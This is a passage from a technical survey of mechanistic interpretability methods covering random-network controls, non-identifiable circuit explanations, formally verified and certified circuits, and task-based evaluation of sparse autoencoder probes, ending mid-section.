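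In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with a standard procedure. The analysis reported parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods similarly return plausible explanations of networks that contain nothing to explain.

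The neuroscientists ran a separate statistical test on each small region of the brain and did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, a test has a one in twenty chance of a false positive when there is no effect. Running 600 such tests would produce about 30 false positives on average, and if the tests are independent, at least one is practically certain.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 600 tests then needs a p-value below 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

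The paper reproduces the salmon result with BERT, an older language model, using random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network. In each layer, they took the directions along which the activations varied most and tested each for correlation with the sentence's sentiment. Several correlated at the 5% level, though the researchers expect none of these weak correlations to survive a correction for multiple testing. Testing 50 directions in each of 12 layers would mean running 600 tests.

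They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. It predicted sentiment better than chance, and a correction for multiple tests would not remove this result, because the information is in the activations. Even an untrained network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations, and the probe can learn from labelled examples which is which. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

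### Probes on trained and untrained networks

A fairer test compares the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on many random ones. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the 5% level only if none of them matches the trained network.

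*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

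The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the input vectors that represent tokens, and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random was highly significant. Training the later layers therefore adds geographical information, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

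### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The same problem occurs outside language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a prediction. The maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the model's weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the same check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. A separate language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activate each feature. In the largest model, the trained and random versions scored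 about the same. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower.

The scores did fall to about chance in one control. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the network could not recognise a repeated word. This suggests that the good scores in the random networks come from the words in the text. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, whether or not training produced it.

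They measured this with entropy, which is 0 if a feature responds to only one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract properties, but it stayed low in the random models.

An SAE can find such features in a random network because random weights can preserve sparse structure in their input. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of coefficients and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same coefficients and new directions. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers can also preserve this kind of structure, and may even create it.

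Heap and colleagues found that a high average description score is not enough to establish that an SAE's features come from training. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from training. Earlier researchers had found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess games.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and randomised part of the SAE instead. They fixed the feature directions at random values in one version and the encoder's weights in another. In a third, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

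| Test | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score for descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part 0.6 times its length (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and the encoder is trained as usual. Still, we can't tell from these scores whether an SAE's directions are the right ones.

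Korznikov and colleagues found the same in artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction seems to offer stronger evidence than descriptions or probes, because it tests a specific algorithm by intervening on the network. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm, such as which name occurs twice in an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence, and the part of a layer that may hold it, then replaces that part's value with its value from another sentence. The network's output should change the same way the algorithm's output does when its variable is swapped. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for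 which this holds.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first use a function φ, called the alignment map, to convert the layer's activation h into new coordinates φ(h). They make the swap in those coordinates and convert back with the inverse, φ⁻¹. The alignment map is usually linear.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any invertible function, any network can match any algorithm perfectly. The proof needs only fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs always give different activations, so that each activation identifies its input. The match then comes from φ rather than the network, because a flexible enough φ can look up the algorithm's variable from the activation and convert the swapped value into whatever activation leads to the required output.

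They also showed that this happens in practice. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on IOI in language models with random weights, and matched the IOI algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but misses any information that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks. However, they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, which suggests a partial answer. A researcher could try maps of increasing complexity on both the trained network and a random one, and count only the difference between the two networks' results as evidence.

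### Choosing a control

Different controls answer different questions, so the choice depends on the claim.

| Control | What a better result on the original suggests |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Training contributes to the result |
| Keep the trained embeddings, randomise the rest | The later layers add something to the embeddings |
| Randomise one block of layers | The result depends on training in that block |
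| Use a partly trained version | The result depends on later training |
| Shuffle the labels | The method is not just fitting noise |
| Rotate a layer's activations at random | The result depends on individual neurons |

Rotation is a useful control for a claim about single neurons, but not for a linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated directions. Several of these controls take no more compute than running the model once, so they are practical for large models.

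Heap and colleagues compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with networks given new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The networks with matched weights gave results closer to those of the trained models. A gap between a trained model and its untrained version may therefore partly reflect the size of the weights rather than anything the model has learned.

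A control that is too easy to beat can also exaggerate a result. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) used word embeddings to predict properties of the things the words name. On one dataset, the score was 0.25 for the real properties and 0.01 for random noise. When they shuffled the properties but kept the same proportion of blanks, the score was 0.10, so part of the original score came from the structure of the dataset. They overstate the problem when they describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the originals, since 0.10 is well below 0.25.

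A random network is often a poor control for a circuit because the network doesn't perform the task. Random circuits in the same trained network are a better comparison.

### Six circuits on trial

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- *Sufficiency.* The circuit should do the task as well as the full model. On a random input, each should be about equally likely to score higher. The circuit fails if the data show that it wins less than 40% or more than 60% of the time.
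- *Localisation.* With the circuit removed, the rest of the network should have no information about the task, so its scores should be unrelated to the full model's. The circuit fails if the two sets of scores are more closely related than they are after random shuffling.
- *Minimality.* Every edge should matter. The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from them. The circuit fails if the effect of any of its own edges is clearly not larger than 90% of these, after a Bonferroni correction.

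They tested two circuits built with tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Sufficiency | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's (tracr) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence (tracr) | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
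| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The sufficiency test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.001 below the model would therefore fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the sufficiency or localisation test means only that the data contained no clear evidence against the circuit, and a pass is more likely when there is little data. The researchers did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

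They therefore added easier tests that compare each circuit with random ones, and all four circuits from trained models did much better on these. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network.

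But damage is an unreliable measure. For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did *more* damage than removing the whole model. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with ones from an altered input, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Replacing every activation with its value from the altered input is the same as running the model on that input, but replacing only some of them mixes the two inputs, which can push the score further from the original.

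The researchers could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit is minimal. Each behaviour therefore has at least two circuits that fit about equally well, the published one and a smaller one inside it.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Counting all the explanations that fit a network is usually impossible, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did so for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs, A and B, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

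They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, about 536 interpretations were consistent with a circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543. They also started from algorithms and looked for neurons that might implement them. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network, all with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

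These totals include many explanations that hardly differ. In another XOR network, two of the algorithms that fit were "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". They map to the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1 and which as 0.

Another example comes from a circuit with 24 interpretations. Two of them differ only in whether one neuron computes "not p" or "neither p nor q", where p and q are the values of two earlier neurons. These gates give different outputs only when p is 0 and q is 1. But p is 0 only when A and B are both 1, and q is 1 only when both are 0, so that combination never occurs.

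Other differences are real. The same neuron can count as different gates depending on the cutoff between activations read as 0 and those read as 1. If its activation is the sum A + B, a cutoff of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cutoff of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The algorithm "A or B, and not both" also fits the circuit in two places, because two neurons in the first hidden layer can each be read as computing "A or B".

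When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates.

XOR has only four distinct inputs, so an explanation has to match only four cases. A language task has many more inputs, which should rule out more explanations, but a language model also has far more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 working circuits in them. Nobody has made a comparable count for a language model.

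### Redundancy and self-repair

One cause of multiple explanations is redundancy, where a network has several routes to the same output and each is enough on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy X, and the output is "A or B". Each circuit in the table runs with the components outside that circuit held at zero.

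| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, but A set to 1 | X = 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the network. Choosing the smallest doesn't single one out, because {A} and {B} are the same size and play the same role in the network. Only the interventions in the last two columns distinguish the circuits, and they select {A, B}. A search for the smallest faithful circuit would therefore leave out the redundancy.

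In this case, someone already knew which interventions to try. In a large network, two routes may be redundant only on some inputs, and finding the interventions that tell them apart is an unsolved problem.

Self-repair is a related cause. When a researcher removes a component, later ones may change their activations to compensate, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads take over when the name movers are missing. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, but without it other heads add 2.5 more than usual. Removing the head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, so a ranking by measured effect would place the head far too low.

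A researcher can tell simple redundancy from self-repair by recording the other components during the ablation. The remaining route behaves as before if there is simple redundancy, as with A and B, while later components change if there is self-repair. The researcher can then hold those components at their original values to measure the head's own contribution, which is 3 in this example.

### Four kinds of failure and their remedies

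A bad explanation can fail in several ways that need different remedies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates them by treating an explanation as a simple model that answers questions about the network, such as "what is the output if we set A to 1?" The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The researcher chooses the questions, the measure D and the kinds of explanation to consider, such as circuits or linear probes.

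| Failure | What it means | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The data are too few or too noisy to estimate L(e) well | Uncorrected tests on the untrained BERT | More data, repeated runs, corrections for multiple tests |
| Poor fit | Even the best explanation considered has a large error | A linear probe for information stored nonlinearly | Report the remaining error and consider other kinds of explanation |
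| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error | Circuits {A} and {B} on ordinary inputs | Ask more questions, restrict the explanations, or report all that fit |
| Wrong quantity | L(e) measures something other than what the claim is about | Treating a successful probe as evidence that the network computes sentiment | A suitable control, or a narrower claim |

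More data reduces estimation error but not the other three. Adding data can therefore help explain why runs disagree, as when SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features. If the disagreement shrinks as the data grow, estimation error probably caused it. If it persists while every run fits equally well, the cause is probably non-identifiability.

The remedy for non-identifiability depends on its source. If many explanations fit because they are so flexible, as with unrestricted alignment maps, the researcher should restrict them, for example by allowing only simple maps. If the network itself has redundant routes, the researcher needs more interventions. When at least one explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never increase it.

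### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers disagree about whether it matters that several explanations fit. On a realist view, a network implements one particular algorithm, and the purpose of interpretability is to find it. If the evidence fits several algorithms equally well, the researcher has not found it yet. Some researchers would choose the simplest, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one.

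On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict what the network will do and help people control it. Physicists don't have to choose between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions.

The two views led to a dispute over a method that looks for a variable in a combination of neurons and then patches it. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that the patch can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misdescribes how the network works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the explanation can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think that clarifying what the explanation is for resolves the dispute.

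Even on the pragmatic view, methods need controls, because a method can seem useful until someone compares it with a random baseline. The view is also more demanding than it seems, because an explanation that predicts a network's behaviour may not be enough to control it. In the example with two routes, circuits {A} and {B} both predict the output on every ordinary input, but someone who relied on {A} and deleted A to switch off the behaviour would change nothing. Rival explanations do no practical harm if they predict the same result for every intervention someone might want to make. If their predictions differ for one of these interventions, running it on the network will rule out at least one explanation.

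## Getting guarantees, and what they cost

A proof about a network can cover every input in a region, whereas an experiment covers only the inputs someone tried. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, February 2026) describes how to search for circuits that come with such proofs. The method relies on a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of an unwanted output. The verifier proves that no allowed input produces that output, finds one that does, or runs out of time.

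### Agreement throughout a region

The region is a small box around each of a few reference images, in which every pixel may change by up to ε. Let G be the full network, C the circuit and δ the largest acceptable gap between their outputs. Hadad and colleagues define two properties:

- *Input robustness.* |C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region, while everything outside the circuit stays at fixed values, such as zero.
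- *Patching robustness.* |C(x, a) − G(x)| ≤ δ for each reference image x and every a, where a is any set of activations that the components outside the circuit can have on an input in the region.

A circuit can be patching-robust without being input-robust. Suppose a network outputs u + v, v stays close to 3 throughout the region, and δ = 1. The circuit {u} is not input-robust when v is replaced with zero, because the output changes by about 3, which is more than δ. The circuit is still patching-robust, because every permitted substitute for v is also close to 3.

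Verifiers check one network at a time, but these properties involve two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger model with a shared input, and use the verifier to check the difference between the two outputs. Bounding each output separately would give too loose a bound on that difference. For example, if an input x lies between 0 and 1, the network outputs 5x and the circuit outputs 4x, then the outputs range from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 4. Those ranges allow a gap as large as 5, but the actual gap is x, which is at most 1. For patching robustness, the network instead runs on its own input z and passes the activations of non-circuit components to the circuit, which runs on x. Checking both properties at once takes three joined copies.

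The verifier computes limits on each neuron's activation over the whole box and carries them forward to the output. If the largest possible gap is within δ, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off, and tries again with tighter limits in each. The number of cases can double with every split, so Hadad and colleagues usually limited each query to 45 seconds.

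### How often unverified circuits failed

Their search removes components one at a time, but only when the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still agrees with the network. They compared it with the same search using an ordinary test, which checks the difference between the circuit's output and the network's on only three reference images. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per task. A circuit failed if its output differed from the network's by more than δ anywhere in the region.

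| Task | Components | ε | Size, ordinary | Failed, ordinary | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 90.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 80.8% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 72.4% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 53.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

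The ordinary search took less than half a second. Its failure rates are high partly because it tested only unaltered images. A search that also tested the worst nearby images it could find might do much better, even without a proof. The rates also depend on what counts as agreement. For digits, the failure rate fell from 81% to 27% when the circuit only had to preserve half of the right answer's lead over the runner-up, instead of matching the right answer's logit to within 2.

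At these settings, the guarantee adds only one to three components, but larger regions require far more. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.05 for digits, the verified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On the runway task, doubling ε to 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. If almost every component matters for some input in the region, a circuit with this guarantee is hardly simpler than the network.

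Tests of patching robustness gave similar results. Between 37% and 67% of the circuits found by substituting zeros or averages failed when the substitutes could be any activations from the region. For the CIFAR-10 network, the verified search took 90 minutes and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, under a strict tolerance of 0.1. The verifier timed out on 31% of the ordinary circuits for this network, and the failure rates exclude them.

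### When single removals are enough

If the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes still passes when components are added, then removing components one at a time leaves no superfluous group behind. Ordinary tests are not monotonic, but Hadad and colleagues show how to build one that is. The circuit must have input robustness and patching robustness at the same time, and the region that supplies the substitute activations must contain the region of inputs.

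This works because adding a component to a circuit that passes reduces the number of cases to check. The verifier has already shown that the output remained acceptable when the component took any value from the patching region. Once added, the component takes only the value it computes, which the verifier has already covered.

The argument also requires that if some components take their activations from one input and the rest from another, a single input in the patching region can produce that mixture. This condition is hard to meet. For example, if components A and B both copy the same pixel, they are always equal, so no input gives A = 0 and B = 1. A researcher could meet the condition by letting every component outside the circuit vary independently over a wide enough range. But the circuit would then have to work under combinations of activations that never occur, and would probably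 need more components.

A monotonic test also offers a way to find the smallest faithful circuit. A *blocking set* is a group of components for which patching the whole group makes the test fail. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does so is the smallest faithful circuit.

Suppose a network has components A to E, and its blocking sets are {A}, {B, C}, {C, D} and any larger sets that contain one of these. The smallest circuit is {A, C}, since C belongs to both {B, C} and {C, D}. A greedy search that removed C first would return {A, B, D}, which is larger even though none of its components can be removed.

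The algorithm tests single components, then pairs, then triples, and records which ones block. After each round, a solver finds the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set found so far. If this set passes verification, it is the smallest circuit. If not, every faithful circuit must still have at least that many components. The solver's problem is itself NP-complete, but existing solvers often handle it quickly.

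Hadad and colleagues ran this on the digit network for 50 images, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. Each image required up to 6,579 queries, which they divided among 14 processors. In some runs, the circuit found by single removals was as small as the lower limit, which proves that no smaller one exists. Applying the same procedure to GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would require testing about 5.7 trillion triples.

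### Circuits that survive edits to the data

Proofs about a region of inputs do not show whether a slightly different dataset would have led to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, tackles that problem without analysing the network's arithmetic at all. The procedure has three steps:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability p.
2. Run a circuit search on what remains.
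3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and keep the components that clearly appear in more than a share τ of the runs.

An edit means adding, removing or replacing one example. The number of edits that a component is certain to survive is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The formula follows from counting votes. An edited example can affect a run only if it is not deleted. With r edits, all of them are deleted with probability pʳ, so they can change the outcome in at most a fraction 1 − pʳ of runs. A component keeps its majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half. For image models, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One edit can then change at most 40% of the votes, which leaves at least 55%. Two edits can change up to 64%, which could leave as little as 31%, so the guarantee covers only one edit (r = 1) to a dataset of 50 images.

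This guarantee is narrower than Anani and colleagues' statement that the circuit stays the same. The proof shows only that a component keeps its majority. Its share of the votes could still fall from 95% to 55%, and rerunning the whole procedure on the edited data would then leave that component out.

For GPT-2 small, they report guarantees against up to r = 59 edits, using p = 0.99 on datasets of 100 prompts. Each run then gets one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs get none, so the result also depends on what the search returns for an empty dataset. The formula for r contains only p and τ, so a large r reflects how little data each run receives. A researcher should ask whether the search can find anything useful in so few examples. On ImageNet, guarantees against 11 or more edits reduced accuracy with 50 images per class, but with 1,000 images the circuits for r = 59 still beat the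 ordinary ones.

The next table compares these circuits with those from a single run of the underlying search. Circuit size is the share of channels (for images) or edges (for language) at which accuracy peaks.

| Model and task | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, certified | Size, single run | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
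| GPT-2 small, harder IOI | 100% | 100% | 20% | 12.5% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The certified circuits score higher than the full ResNet-101, which gets 78% on the same images, but each circuit is for one class, and Anani and colleagues tested it only on images of that class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full model is right 7% of the time and the circuits 94%, which suggests that the circuits favour their own class rather than reproduce the network. The smaller circuit sizes on the language tasks are better evidence, because those circuits also had to give the right answer on new prompts.

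Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure 40 times on the same data with different random deletions. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.973 across 100 ImageNet classes, and it stayed above 0.95 for the ten least stable classes. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough to make the votes precise. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 0.561 for language models, but the two averages aren't comparable because their bootstrap changes the data.

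Getting a guarantee can take little extra time. Finding a certified circuit for one ImageNet class took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single run, because the search scores each image once and reuses the scores. ACDC cannot reuse scores, so it would need 1,000 full runs.

### What each guarantee leaves open

| Guarantee | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input robustness | The circuit nearly agrees with the network on every input in a region | Inputs outside the region, and other substitute activations |
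| Patching robustness | The circuit's output withstands any substitute activations from a region | Inputs other than the reference ones |
| Minimal size | No group of components is superfluous, or no smaller circuit exists | Whether a different circuit passes the same test |
| Stability under edits | Each component keeps its majority after up to r edits to the data | Whether the circuit reproduces the network |

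No guarantee in this table implies all the others. For example, the full network agrees with itself on every input but is rarely minimal. The guarantees also don't show that a person has interpreted the circuit correctly, because a verifier compares outputs and doesn't check labels such as "detects crocodile teeth".

A researcher can test a reading more directly by writing it as a program. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this for a circuit that predicts which quotation mark should close a string. The program matched the circuit on every example in the dataset, but a solver then found an input on which they differed. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the circuit gave a single quotation mark and the program gave a double one. For a circuit that matches brackets, the solver proved that the program agrees with a small network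 fitted to the circuit's answers on all allowed inputs. Even this proof shows only that the program and the network give the same answers, and they may reach those answers by different steps.

### What stands in the way of language models

The largest network in Hadad and colleagues' experiments has 72 components at the level they studied. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that circuit verification and compact proofs of accuracy still work only on small models. Certified Circuits works on GPT-2 small and ResNet-101 because it needs only the output of a search, so the compute it needs depends on the search, not on how hard the network is to verify.

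Verifiers work best on weighted sums and piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. Attention multiplies input-dependent quantities together twice, once to compute the attention weights and once to apply them. Normalisation divides by a quantity that also depends on the input. Each of these products and quotients loosens the bounds or makes the solver's problem harder.

Somani avoided this by changing the model. Starting from a network of GPT-2 small's size with simpler attention and activation functions, Somani removed all 25 normalisation steps with little harm to its predictions. A search for the circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark had selected two attention heads. Somani replaced both heads' attention patterns with short programs and retrained only these heads' remaining weights. A new search then kept only one of the heads, leaving a circuit of three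 edges. A solver verified the circuit's answers on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds.

For these prompts, Somani also proved that the choice survives any change of up to ε = 0.01 in each entry of the final residual stream. Without normalisation, the choice survives all such changes exactly when the chosen logit leads the other by more than ε · Σ|uᵢ − wᵢ|, where uᵢ and wᵢ are the weights that turn entry i into the two logits.

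The proof applies to the rebuilt model. Before the replacement, the trained model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct with both heads deleted, so it had another way to produce most of them. On bracket matching, a similar task, the only circuit that made no mistakes on new prompts contained all 144 heads.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify SAEs and transcoders one layer at a time. They take a sentence, find synonyms for its words and build a region that contains the activations the synonyms produce. A verifier then computes an upper bound, over that region, on the difference between the layer's real activations and the SAE's reconstruction, or between the MLP's output and the transcoder's.

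In GPT-2, the largest error in any entry of the first layer's SAE was typically below 1, about as much as the activations changed when the words did. Deliberate searches for bad inputs also found larger errors in later layers, so the verifier's weakness doesn't fully explain why its results were worse there. Retraining one SAE to reduce the verifier's limit cut that limit by about 90%. But of the 20 most active features on the original sentence, only two or three were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. Some of this instability comes from the model, since replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

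Ladner and Althoff also verified individual layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which is still much smaller than a frontier model. Verifying a whole model would require showing that every output of one layer falls inside the region verified for the next. The verified regions are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. When they carry limits through many layers instead, the limits become too loose to be useful. Even a perfect reconstruction could miss an unsafe concept, because a dictionary with too few features may have none for it.

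A different architecture can greatly reduce the computation needed for guarantees. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study networks that process each input feature separately and add up the results. They look for the smallest set of features that, when fixed, guarantees a decision while the others vary within given limits. For an ordinary network, this can take exponentially many queries to a verifier. For an additive network, one can first compute how far each feature could lower the score and sort the features by that amount. A binary search then finds which features to fix in a logarithmic number of queries. Suppose the score is 10 above the threshold and five features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. The first three can vary freely, because together they lower the score by at most 6. Letting the fourth vary as well could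 lower it by 12, so the smallest explanation fixes the last two. Transformers do not allow this shortcut, because attention makes the effect of one token depend on the others.

### Choosing a guarantee

The right guarantee depends on what someone wants to do with the circuit.

| Use | Suitable check | Where it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit in place of the network near known inputs | Input robustness | Networks with a few dozen components |
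| Claim that nearby changes in the rest of the network don't matter | Patching robustness | The same |
| Claim that the circuit contains nothing superfluous | Single removals with a monotonic test | The same, if the mixing condition holds |
| Claim that no smaller circuit exists | Blocking sets | Very small networks |
| Publish components that don't hinge on a few examples | Stability under edits | Any model on which repeated searches are affordable |
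| Rely on the circuit for a fixed list of inputs | Run every input on the list | Any model |

A statistical check is usually the only practical way to measure how often a circuit agrees with an unmodified language model on an open-ended set of inputs. If the two agree on all of n randomly drawn inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 3/n of such inputs. With 3,000 inputs, that is 0.1%. This bound holds only if the researcher chooses the circuit before drawing the inputs. One of Somani's bracket circuits was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones.

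This limit applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so it gives little protection against someone who looks for inputs on which the circuit fails. When that is a risk, the researcher should search for such inputs too. The search can refute a claim of agreement but can't prove it. Where a verifier also works, the true worst error lies between the largest error the search finds and the limit the verifier proves.

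## Whether imperfect results are good enough to act on

An interpretability method can be approximate and unstable and still be useful. Someone deciding whether to rely on a method can often test whether it is useful without settling whether the explanation behind it is correct. They choose a task and compare the method with the simplest alternative on data not used to build either one.

### Judging a method by a task

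Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to this approach after a disappointing year. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The error fell, but the team couldn't say how low it needed to be or what a lower error would make possible.

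The team now recommends testing ideas on a "proxy task", a measurable problem that stands in for one researchers can't study yet, such as how to evaluate future models. Success on a good proxy should change a researcher's mind about whether they are making progress on the real problem. A bad proxy can mislead them. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception entirely.

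Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) add that a result should hold across random seeds and settings, and that an intervention should leave the model's other abilities intact. They cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's output. Evidence that a feature can steer a model is therefore not enough reason to use it instead of prompting or fine-tuning.

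### SAE probes and ordinary probes

The best-studied comparison is between ordinary linear probes, which use every number in a model's activation, and SAE probes, which use only a few features. For instance, the SAE probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) use the k features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples.

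There were good reasons to expect SAE probes to do better when data are scarce or misleading. A classifier with ten features has few weights to fit, so it should need less data. If one of those features represents harmful requests, the classifier should also be less likely to rely on something incidental, such as message length.

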